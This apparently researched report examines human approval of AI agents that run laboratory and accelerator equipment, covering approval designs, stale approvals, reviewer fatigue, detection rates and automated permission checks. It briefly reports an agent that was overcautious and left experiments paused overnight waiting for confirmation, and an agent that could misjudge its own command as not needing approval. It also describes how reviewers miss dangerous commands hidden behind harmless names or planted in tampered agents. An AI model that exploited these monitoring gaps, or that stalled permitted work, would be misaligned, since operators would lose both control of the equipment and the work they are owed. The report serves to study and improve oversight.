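Only the second script changed the machine. The assistant runs code in read-only mode by default, and at the ALS the operators had configured it to require their approval for all write access. The run was therefore human-in-the-loop, although Hellert and colleagues call it autonomous. Approval applies to a whole script, so one decision could allow every gap movement in it. Hellert and colleagues do not report whether the operator changed the code or how long they spent reviewing it.

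Hellert and colleagues report that preparation time fell by two orders of magnitude, from several hours of writing and debugging scripts to a few minutes. They describe no timed trial in which an expert and the assistant prepared the same experiment, so the several hours are an estimate of how long the job typically takes. *Osprey* gives a couple of hours for the same task, which a hundredfold saving would reduce to little more than a minute.

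The saving also applies only to preparation, since the measurement itself took about an hour either way. If preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job went from six hours to just over one, which is nearly six times faster. If the operator then spent 15 minutes reading the script, preparation would take 18 minutes. That is still about 17 times faster than five hours, so approval doesn't have to cancel out the advantage of using an agent.

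The developers have since replaced Osprey's own planning software with a general-purpose coding agent, currently Claude Code, and kept the safety checks around it. By May 2026, seven US accelerator facilities had deployed Osprey.

### Approving commands, plans, code or risky actions

The ALS scan shows what a person would see at each point where the software could ask for approval.

| Approval point | What the person sees | What they can miss |
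|---|---|---|
| Each command | One device's channel and its new gap | Whether the whole sequence makes sense |
| The plan | The stages and their order | The gap values and any mistakes in the code, because neither exists yet |
| The code | The range, the loop and the waiting times | Bugs that are hard to spot by reading |
| Risky actions only | The steps that the rules class as risky | Steps wrongly classed as routine, and harmful combinations |

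Approving each command gives the operator the clearest view of a single change, but it works poorly for a scan. Thirty points in each direction means about 60 gap settings per device. At roughly 6 seconds each, the sweep takes 6 minutes, not counting magnet movement. Approvals of 10 seconds each would add another 10 minutes. The pauses could also spoil the measurement, because a slow drift in the beam might look like a difference between opening and closing the gap. The operator may also be reading less carefully by the fortieth prompt.

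Plan approval takes one decision and can catch a misunderstanding early, such as a plan to scan the wrong devices. But reviewing a plan doesn't always improve it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying bills. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

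Participants who could edit the agent's plan slightly improved a faulty one, from 2.0 to about 2.35 on a five-point scale. On three tasks where the plan was already perfect, their edits lowered average scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent reached the correct result 54% of the time with no human involvement, 47% when people could edit only the plan, 53% when they could correct only its actions, and 56% when they could do both. The overall differences were not statistically significant.

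Letting participants correct the agent's actions clearly helped on one task, in which the agent tended to choose the wrong travel itinerary. With automatic planning, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) cites this study when recommending automatic planning with human involvement during execution for many critical systems. The study only weakly supports that recommendation, since the combination did no better across all six tasks than leaving the agent alone. Trained operators who know their machine may do better than these participants, but the study didn't test that.

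Code approval fits the ALS scan better than the other options. The first script has calculated the gaps by the time the second is ready, so a reviewer can check the range, the loop and the 5-second wait together. However, the reviewer must be able to read code, and can easily overlook a mistake such as a relative move in place of an absolute one.

Osprey's guide *Human Approval*, which documents an earlier version of the software, describes settings that require approval for all code or only for code that writes to the control system. With the second setting, the software searches each script for known write commands. If it misses one, it doesn't request approval, so a separate barrier has to stop scripts in read-only mode from writing. The ALS runs scripts in containers that have their own read and write restrictions.

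The last option reserves approval for risky actions. LAP sorts operations into four classes. Emergency stops are always allowed, and routine, reversible operations such as an X-ray scan of a powder need no approval. Operations that use up an irreplaceable sample, cost a lot or are hard to reverse need either fresh approval or a standing permission. Hazardous operations, such as those with lasers or high voltage, need approval from a designated safety authority, and the instrument must report that its interlocks are in order.

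Guidance from the cloud provider AWS has a middle tier in which the agent acts without an operator's approval but notifies the operator. AWS also warns against approving all future operations of one type without limiting their parameters. For example, an operator who approves every motor move because the first few were small has also approved large ones.

Classifying commands by risk saves the most time, but it only works if the classes are right. Zhu and colleagues point out that a laboratory might label a hazardous operation as routine through carelessness or to avoid approval prompts. Steps that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, such as making a compound that reacts with air and then measuring it in the open. One of Osprey's settings lets Claude decide whether a call needs approval. This is convenient, but if the model misjudges the risk of its own command, it may also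 wrongly decide that the command doesn't need approval.

### Stale approval

An approval becomes stale when the machine changes between the decision and the action. Suppose an agent wants to move a detector along a rail from the 200 mm mark to the 50 mm mark. The sample holder extends to the 30 mm mark, which leaves 20 mm of clearance. At 2:05 the operator approves the move, and it joins a queue behind a scan. At 2:10 a colleague at another computer moves the holder 40 mm towards the detector, so it now extends to 70 mm. At 2:20 the approved command runs, and the detector hits the holder on its way to 50 mm.

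The operator's decision was correct at 2:05. The command had not changed, so its fingerprint would still match, and it was within the motor's limits. To catch the problem, the software has to compare the machine's current state with what the operator assumed. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which it is valid, then checking these again before execution. In this case, the conditions could be that the holder still ends at 30 mm and that the approval is less than ten minutes old. Checking either condition would have stopped the move and sent the request back to the operator.

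The sample code in Osprey's *Human Approval* guide contains no such check and runs the approved code directly when the workflow resumes after approval. *Osprey* rightly presents the ability to save a paused task and continue it later as an advantage, but the recheck matters more when the pause is longer.

A recheck alone can't rule out a collision, because the colleague could move the sample holder while the detector is travelling. At 5 mm per second, the detector takes 30 seconds to cover 150 mm. The software therefore also needs a lock that gives one user or program exclusive control of both the detector and the holder.

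If the software locks the instrument as soon as the agent proposes a move, nobody else can use it while the request waits for an answer. Locking after approval avoids this, but the software must then recheck after it locks the instrument, because a colleague could still move the holder between an earlier recheck and the lock. The safest efficient order is to approve, lock, recheck, move and unlock.

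A lock can itself cause trouble if a program crashes while holding it. Du and colleagues want locks to record their owner and scope, expire safely and let an operator revoke them. In LAP, an agent has to keep renewing its reservation. Each new reservation gets a higher number, so the instrument can reject a command sent under an old one.

A lock also works only if everyone's commands pass through it. Many beamlines use the Bluesky Queue Server, a program that runs one operation at a time and refuses a write during a scan. But Du and colleagues warn that it can't detect a command from a separate control program or an operator moving a motor directly. The colleague in the example could have moved the holder this way. The lock should therefore be in a layer that all users share, such as the control system or the motor's firmware. No single queue controls the accelerator at the Advanced Photon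 Source, and Osprey doesn't yet settle conflicts between agents over the same subsystem. The facility relies on tight limits on what the agents can write. Software can't prevent someone from pushing the holder by hand, and in that case only a physical safeguard such as a collision sensor can stop the detector.

### Waiting, staffing and nights

Approval lengthens a run by the number of requests multiplied by the average wait. For example, 40 requests with an average wait of three minutes add two hours. Most of the wait may pass before anyone notices the prompt. Reviewing also takes effort. In a study by He and colleagues, participants who reviewed both plans and actions received pay for ten minutes beyond the expected 30 and reported a higher mental workload.

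Keeping an approver available around the clock is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes at least five people working up to 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays and illness. Large accelerators already have operators on duty at night, so approving commands there mainly takes up their attention. A small university laboratory may have nobody in the building after 6 p.m.

Self-driving laboratories produce much of their output when no one is there. Zhu and colleagues cite a mobile robot in Liverpool that carried out about 700 experiments in eight days, and the A-Lab in Berkeley, which ran unattended for 17 days. If someone had needed to approve every Liverpool experiment and had been there only eight hours a day, the same work at the same pace would have taken 24 days.

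Operators can reduce this loss, but each method has a drawback. Someone on call can approve from home, as the Accelerator Assistant's remote access would allow, but they can't look at the sample. Operators can also approve a whole night's plan before leaving, but the later steps then rely on information that is many hours old, and the arrangement is close to campaign approval. One example in Osprey's guide requires less approval when an operator is working between nine and five and full approval at other times. This is cautious, but it produces more requests when fewer people are there to answer them.

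Zhu and colleagues propose keeping individual approval for rare, hazardous actions and using standing permissions with a defined scope for frequent ones. They want to reduce reviewers' fatigue as much as save time, because a reviewer who approves commands without reading them provides no protection. Fewer and clearer requests give reviewers a chance to read each one, though they may still miss bad commands.

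### Processes that are too fast for approval

Approval can work only if a person has time to notice the request, understand it and answer before the action is due. Suppose a heater is warming a sample by 0.5 °C per second and the sample is 5 °C away from damage. The agent proposes to cut the power, and the operator has 10 seconds to approve. If they need 20 seconds to notice and read the prompt, the sample will be damaged before they approve.

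Better screens and training can shorten the approval delay, but even someone waiting for a simple signal needs about a quarter of a second to respond. In that time, electrons complete more than 350,000 laps of the Advanced Light Source's 200-metre ring, roughly measured, so nobody could approve individual corrections to their path. The Advanced Photon Source makes such corrections with a fast feedback system. An agent there compared the beam's motion before and after the system came on in two sectors, but it did not make the corrections itself.

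Language models are also too slow for such work. The GPT-3.5 heater controller described earlier took 34 seconds on average to respond on real hardware. Newer models may be quicker, but removing the approver would not make a language model fast enough to steer an electron beam. A conventional controller has to run very fast processes, with interlocks to stop it if something goes wrong. The agent can propose the controller's goal and limits, and a person can approve them in advance.

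At the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser in California, Osprey's agent set up an optimisation routine that increased the intensity of the laser's pulses. The agent chose the algorithm, the variables, their ranges and the objective. A reviewer can check these choices before the routine starts, but can't know every setting it will try.

Requiring a person to approve each command limits an agent most when the process is too fast for the person but not for the agent, such as one that needs a new setting every few seconds for several hours. The operator then has to approve a range of actions in advance or give the job to a conventional controller.

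## How often do human reviewers catch a bad command?

In recent experiments with AI agents, people rejected between 14% and 76% of the bad commands they saw. This share, the detection rate, determines how much protection human approval gives. The experiments all used office or programming tasks. There seem to be no comparable measurements for people who approve an agent's commands to laboratory equipment, so any estimate for equipment has to draw on these experiments and on older research into automated machines.

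Much of the older research starts from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper describes process plants where computers had taken over normal operation and people only had to watch and step in when something went wrong. Designers automated these plants partly because they considered operators unreliable, but left the operators with whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate, including checking the computer. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

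Someone who approves an agent's commands has a similar job, and four problems can make them bad at it. They may believe a plausible proposal despite evidence against it (automation bias). Their attention may fade during a long, uneventful watch. They may stop reading after too many prompts (approval fatigue). Or they may no longer have the skill and current knowledge of the machine's state needed to judge a command or take over. Reducing fatigue won't necessarily help with automation bias, because a well-rested reviewer who reads every word can still accept a plausible but wrong proposal.

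### Plausible but wrong proposals

The study of everyday tasks by He and colleagues, described in the previous section, also measured whether people trusted the right plans. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent put both transactions into a single step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it would have skipped one of them. A tutorial had explained the plan format to participants who could edit plans.

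Participants then said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. Depending on the task and how much control they had, only 3–27% of them correctly distrusted a flawed plan, while 75–97% correctly trusted a sound one. These results are not far from the 0% and 100% that someone who trusted every plan would score. Being able to edit the plan didn't reliably make their trust more accurate. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, but a newer model wouldn't necessarily make review easier, because its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

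People do even worse when someone has tampered with the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that the researchers had manipulated, for example by hiding a note in a résumé. Only 8.6% noticed a problem. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. The deceptions were deliberate, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often people catch unintentional errors.

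*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task, and made results worse when the AI was better.

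This suggests that an approver helps most when they know something the agent doesn't, such as that a sample melts at 60 °C. But average performance is an incomplete measure of a safety check. An approver who rejects several good commands and stops one that would have destroyed a detector makes more errors than the agent would have alone, but may still be worth employing.

### Rare events and long watches

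Bainbridge wrote, citing earlier experiments on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring, which leaves the problem of who notices when an alarm fails.

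Shorter shifts help with fading attention, but rarity also makes people miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images cluttered with other objects, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

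Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test cases into the normal work of radiologists screening for breast cancer, where cancers are rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half had cancer.

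In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets are rare, people still tell them from other objects about as well, but want stronger evidence before reporting one. A reviewer might do the same if most of their rejections turn out to be mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 75% of the harmful commands and 15% of the good ones. They will stop seven or eight harmful commands and about 150 good ones, so around 95% of their rejections will be mistakes. Each mistake delays the work and may annoy a colleague. The reviewer learns to reject only commands that look very suspicious, so more of the harmful ones get through.

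As agents improve, bad commands become rarer, which may lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of them. The equipment can still be safer overall because there are fewer bad commands to miss. But an operator can't assume that a reviewer who caught most of an early agent's mistakes will catch the same share of a better agent's.

### Approval fatigue

Most of the evidence on repeated approval comes from software agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask people to approve actions as they come up. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of its approval requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

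Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 hired professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

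Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated replacement for these prompts. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

The detection rate was much higher in a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, where players approved or blocked a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays, they caught about two thirds of the threats. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. Many also blocked harmless commands, and only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game and Anthropic's test differ in too many ways to isolate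 one cause, but the difference in detection rates is consistent with the research on rare targets.

The threat players missed most often in the game was "npm run analyze", which they approved 65% of the time. It sounds like a routine analysis, but it ran a script that sent data to an outside server, as the log just above the prompt showed. A laboratory command named "align_sample" could hide a dangerous motor movement in the same way.

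In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of the 105, and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. According to the paper, people who face hundreds of prompts they can't interpret choose to allow everything. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

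Users often change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In *Measuring agent autonomy*, an account of Anthropic's research on millions of interactions, new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had partly moved from approving actions to observing them, which suits code better than equipment because a user can often undo a bad edit.

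Approval fatigue may be milder in laboratories, where one approval can cover an hour-long scan and a mistake can ruin an instrument the operator cares about. But a physical command can be harder to judge from its text, because its safety may depend on the sample. The detection rates from software therefore shouldn't be applied directly in a safety case for equipment. Still, the fall in detection after dozens of prompts is a good reason to avoid sending an operator that many.

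### Losing the skill to take over

An approver sometimes has to correct the process as well as reject a command, for example when an agent has left a furnace at the wrong temperature. Bainbridge described how experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a year may control the process like a beginner. They also have to take over when something has usually already gone wrong, which makes the task harder.

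Operators also need to know what the machine is currently doing. In the plants Bainbridge described, people who controlled the process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A scientist who gets an approval request on their phone at 3 a.m. has not had that preparation, even if they know the instrument well.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a job. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people coped worse when the automation failed and knew less about the state of their task. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. An agent crosses roughly the same boundary when it goes from interpreting temperature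 readings to proposing the next setpoint, so an approver may lose awareness of the task even though they still make the final decision.

Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off applies to complex workplaces. Few of the 18 experiments used real operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the evidence against the trade-off hadn't properly tested it. ("DOA" is the degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.) The experiments give good reason to expect some loss of awareness, but a particular laboratory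 can't use them to predict how large the loss will be.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The car didn't need her approval to drive, brake or steer, so she was an observer.

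The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and didn't correctly predict her path. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds were left. Uber had programmed it to then hold back emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, which left the operator to respond. The operator had been looking down at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and didn't brake until after it.

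The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It could check recordings of its operators' behaviour but rarely did.

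Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own system was driving. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in the car and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

The Tempe crash shows how a design can come to depend on a person's attention. Uber's system delayed its own braking for a second because its designers expected someone to be watching. One crash can't show how often human monitors fail, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on whether partial automation makes drivers look away from the road.

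### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

The obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that confining Claude Code's commands to a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The article doesn't report how often users caught bad commands in the remaining prompts, so it isn't clear whether they read those prompts more carefully.

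One experiment suggests that human reviewers may miss many bad commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Others first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four types of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

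Most of the additional overreach came from actions that people approved when asked. People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were shown, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything. Perhaps they felt already protected by their rules, although the experiment didn't test this. Total time, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably shorter either. An operator who reduces the number of prompts should therefore check whether detection improves.

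It also matters which prompts remain. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They clearly engage more with plans, although many of those rejections probably concern taste or scope rather than danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone. For a heater, this could help reviewers distinguish a five-degree change to an empty stage from the same change to an irreplaceable protein.

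The agent can also decide when to ask a human. In a 2026 submission to the US standards institute NIST, Anthropic reported that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest. Asking catches some cases where the agent is unsure, but not those where it is confidently wrong.

### Previews of what a command will do

Better evidence supports improving what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the recipient and the tool, but not sending the raw data.

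The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to one of four prompt designs. Each volunteer judged six good requests and six bad ones.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The command, the user's original limits and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
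| The same facts, plus a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers rejected more good requests as well as more bad ones, so perhaps the fuller prompts just made them more suspicious. A standard measure from signal detection theory, called d′, separates suspicion from the ability to tell good from bad:

d′ = z(share of bad requests rejected) − z(share of good requests rejected)

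Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who rejects at random has a d′ of 0, no matter how often they reject. For the short description, d′ is −0.13 − (−1.38), or about 1.3. For the statement of the combined effect, it is 0.70 − (−1.07), or about 1.8. Reviewers therefore did get better at telling the requests apart.

Most of the gain came from adding information. The last step, from the full log to a statement of the combined effect, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half the requests were bad, far more than an approver would normally see, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use.

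The same idea could apply to equipment. If an agent loads a protein in the morning and asks for 80 °C in the afternoon, the prompt could show that the heater holds that protein, which unfolds at 60 °C. This preview is only as accurate as the records and physical model behind it. If someone swapped the sample without logging it, the prompt would convincingly describe the wrong sample. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing.

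### Independent checks

Software can also review commands. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company showed its 1,053 testers, and the rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The check stopped 800 commands that people had approved and missed only six that people had stopped. Using both would have raised the share caught only slightly, to 89.6%, or 943 commands.

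Multiplying the miss rates of the automated check and the human reviewers would make the combination look safer than it was. The automated check missed 116 commands. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, the reviewers would have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16, but they caught only six. The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

The automated check does worse on less obvious dangers. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's finding that the check missed 17% of real cases where the agent overstepped its task. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because the check didn't cover file edits. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

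None of these tests involved physical equipment. A check on physical equipment should use different information from the agent's, such as a reading from a separate temperature sensor, because a second language model that reads the same wrong sample label may well approve the same wrong temperature.

### Planted test proposals

Operators can measure how often their reviewers catch bad commands by occasionally inserting one that cannot run, even if approved. Anthropic's experiment did this by changing only the text of the prompt. If a reviewer rejects 15 of 20 planted commands, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. That range is wide, so a useful estimate takes dozens of tests. The tests also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because catching an absurd request for 8,000 °C shows very little about whether a reviewer would catch those.

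Planted tests may also improve detection. In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, several attempts to reduce misses of rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked. People kept a better threshold for reporting a target when they returned to images where targets were rare. A laboratory could try the same by starting each shift with ten minutes of practice prompts.

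Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Planted commands carry some of that risk if reviewers can't tell a test from a real fault. Telling reviewers immediately after they decide on a planted command that it was a test avoids this, and also gives them the feedback that helped in Wolfe's experiments. The software has to block every planted command, even if the reviewer approves it.

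### Trained operators

Training has to cover more than the approval screen. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if manual control isn't practical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so operators should also practise general ways of diagnosing problems.

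Experience with deceptive agents may help too. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, more than 90% of the participants who recognised the risks said the experience had made them more cautious. But these are self-reports, and even experts miss things they are looking for, as the radiologists did with 30% of rare cancers. Training helps more with diagnosing problems and taking over, because an untrained person may not know what to do at all. Bainbridge expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice in normal work.

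## What do agents achieve and get wrong under full execution?

Agents have run delicate instruments for most of a day and produced useful results without anyone approving each command. Their most revealing mistakes come from misunderstanding what is physically happening, such as treating foam in a sample as a software bug. In the best-documented cases, people still built the set-up, chose the limits and decided whether the results were right.

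### The Model Hardware Standard

Connecting an agent to a laboratory's instruments can take weeks or months, because each device tends to have its own programming interface. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. Anthropic says MHS reduces this work to hours or minutes. The standard began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and works with models from any company.

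Each device gets a driver with two basic commands, "read" and "write". For a heater, these could be "get temperature" and "set temperature". The driver also describes the device on the network in a standard format, so agents and other devices can find it.

Some facts an agent needs, such as the weight of a robot arm, aren't in any code. Users write these into the driver as tags in ordinary language, or let an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples. The file can only be as complete as the tags, and its limits may not account for a particular sample.

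An agent can control a device through MCP tools, typed commands or code files. MCP tools and typed commands suit work where the agent checks each result before choosing its next action. A code file can chain commands to several devices and run them faster than the model could reason about them.

The standard is still at an early stage. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, a post by an AWS project adding support for MHS, says that agents operate within each device's declared limits by default, but that Anthropic and Janelia are still validating the safety design. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source and publish findings from the preview at the same time, but neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

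### Reasoning at every step or writing a script

Under "full execution", an agent can control the equipment step by step or write a program that controls it. Claude did both in one of Anthropic's tests. It adjusted a laser, looked through a camera to see how the beam had moved, and adjusted it again. Once it had worked out how the adjustments affected the beam, it wrote a deterministic script, which always responds to the same readings in the same way. The script aligns the laser with a single command and doesn't need a model to reason while it runs.

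While Claude is still exploring, a person could review its adjustments only one at a time, each alongside the latest camera image, because Claude hasn't chosen the next one yet. They could read the whole script in advance, including how far it can turn each control, when it stops and what it does if the camera loses the beam. They could also test the script several hundred times and then keep using the same program, which isn't possible with an agent whose model or prompt changes.

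A script may not cover what actually happens. In *PLanAR*, Guo, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm move three pieces of fruit into a bowl, and a person took the second piece out of the gripper and put it back on the table. The robot carried on as if it were still holding the fruit when it followed a fixed plan, but when a model checked the result of each action, the system detected the problem, made a new plan and finished the job.

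Those checks only help if the model correctly identifies what happened. In separate tests of this skill, Gemini 3 Flash was right every time, Claude Opus 4.5 65% of the time and GPT-5.2 58% of the time. A common error was reporting that the gripper was empty after it had picked something up. Moving three objects takes six checks, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets all six right only about 53% of the time.

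These models date from about late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But if a sensor measures the right thing, a script can check its own results without a model to interpret a picture. The best results so far from MHS came from a script of this kind.

### QuEra's laser controller

QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. Each laser has to stay "locked" to an exact frequency, but vibration or a change in temperature can break the lock. The laser can then settle at a wrong frequency and look stable there. After the more severe disturbances, an expert had to restore the lock by hand, which took 5 to 10 minutes and sometimes meant driving to the laboratory at night.

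QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a program that restores a laser's lock after a disturbance. Claude worked through MHS on a dedicated test set-up with about $700,000 of hardware. It proposed a recovery method, tried it on the real laser, read the instruments and revised the method, often overnight. The finished program identifies the kind of disturbance and runs the matching recovery. It reports success only if the lock signal has returned and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength.

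QuEra then caused seven types of disturbance, 100 times each, without specifying the type to the program. The program restored the lock in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. This took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier disturbances and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. All five failures had the same cause in the test set-up, and the program correctly reported each one.

The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times on its own during the project, and the system recovered every time. This is encouraging because nobody chose those disturbances. However, the 43 recoveries alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. QuEra has not yet moved the program from the test set-up to its live quantum computers.

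The 99.3% therefore describes a conventional program that an agent wrote, since no AI is involved when the program runs. In a second part of the project, QuEra asked the agent to improve the quality of the lock by tuning twelve settings that affect one another. This is better evidence about full execution by an agent, because the AI takes part whenever the tuning runs. The agent tried about 12,500 combinations. If a person had needed 10 seconds to approve each one, approval alone would have taken almost 35 hours.

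Some combinations made the laser lose its lock, and the system reversed them. None made the laser jump to a wrong frequency. With the final settings, the laser kept its lock for about 19 hours unattended. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost lock about 30 times. Measurements on an instrument the agent could not influence showed that the agent's settings were as good as a specialist's manual tuning across most of the range. Those settings also suppressed a source of noise near 220 kHz that the specialist's tuning had left in place.

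QuEra says its engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. Since the agent worked overnight and tried thousands of settings, "every step" presumably means each stage of the project, not each command. The engineers' knowledge of the laser also mattered, as one specialist more than once stopped the agent from spending time on an approach that looked right but wasn't.

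Even with permission to act alone, the agent was sometimes too cautious to do so. *Model Hardware Standard*, the technology company noze's summary of accounts by Anthropic's partners, reports that the agent often waited for a person to confirm actions it judged even slightly risky. Some experiments stayed paused all night as a result.

### Dose-response curves at Carnegie Mellon

A dose-response experiment measures how an effect changes as the concentration of a substance rises. According to Anthropic, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran such experiments about three times faster with an agent that coordinated a pipetting robot, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras. The equipment was spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the times it compared or say whether they include set-up.

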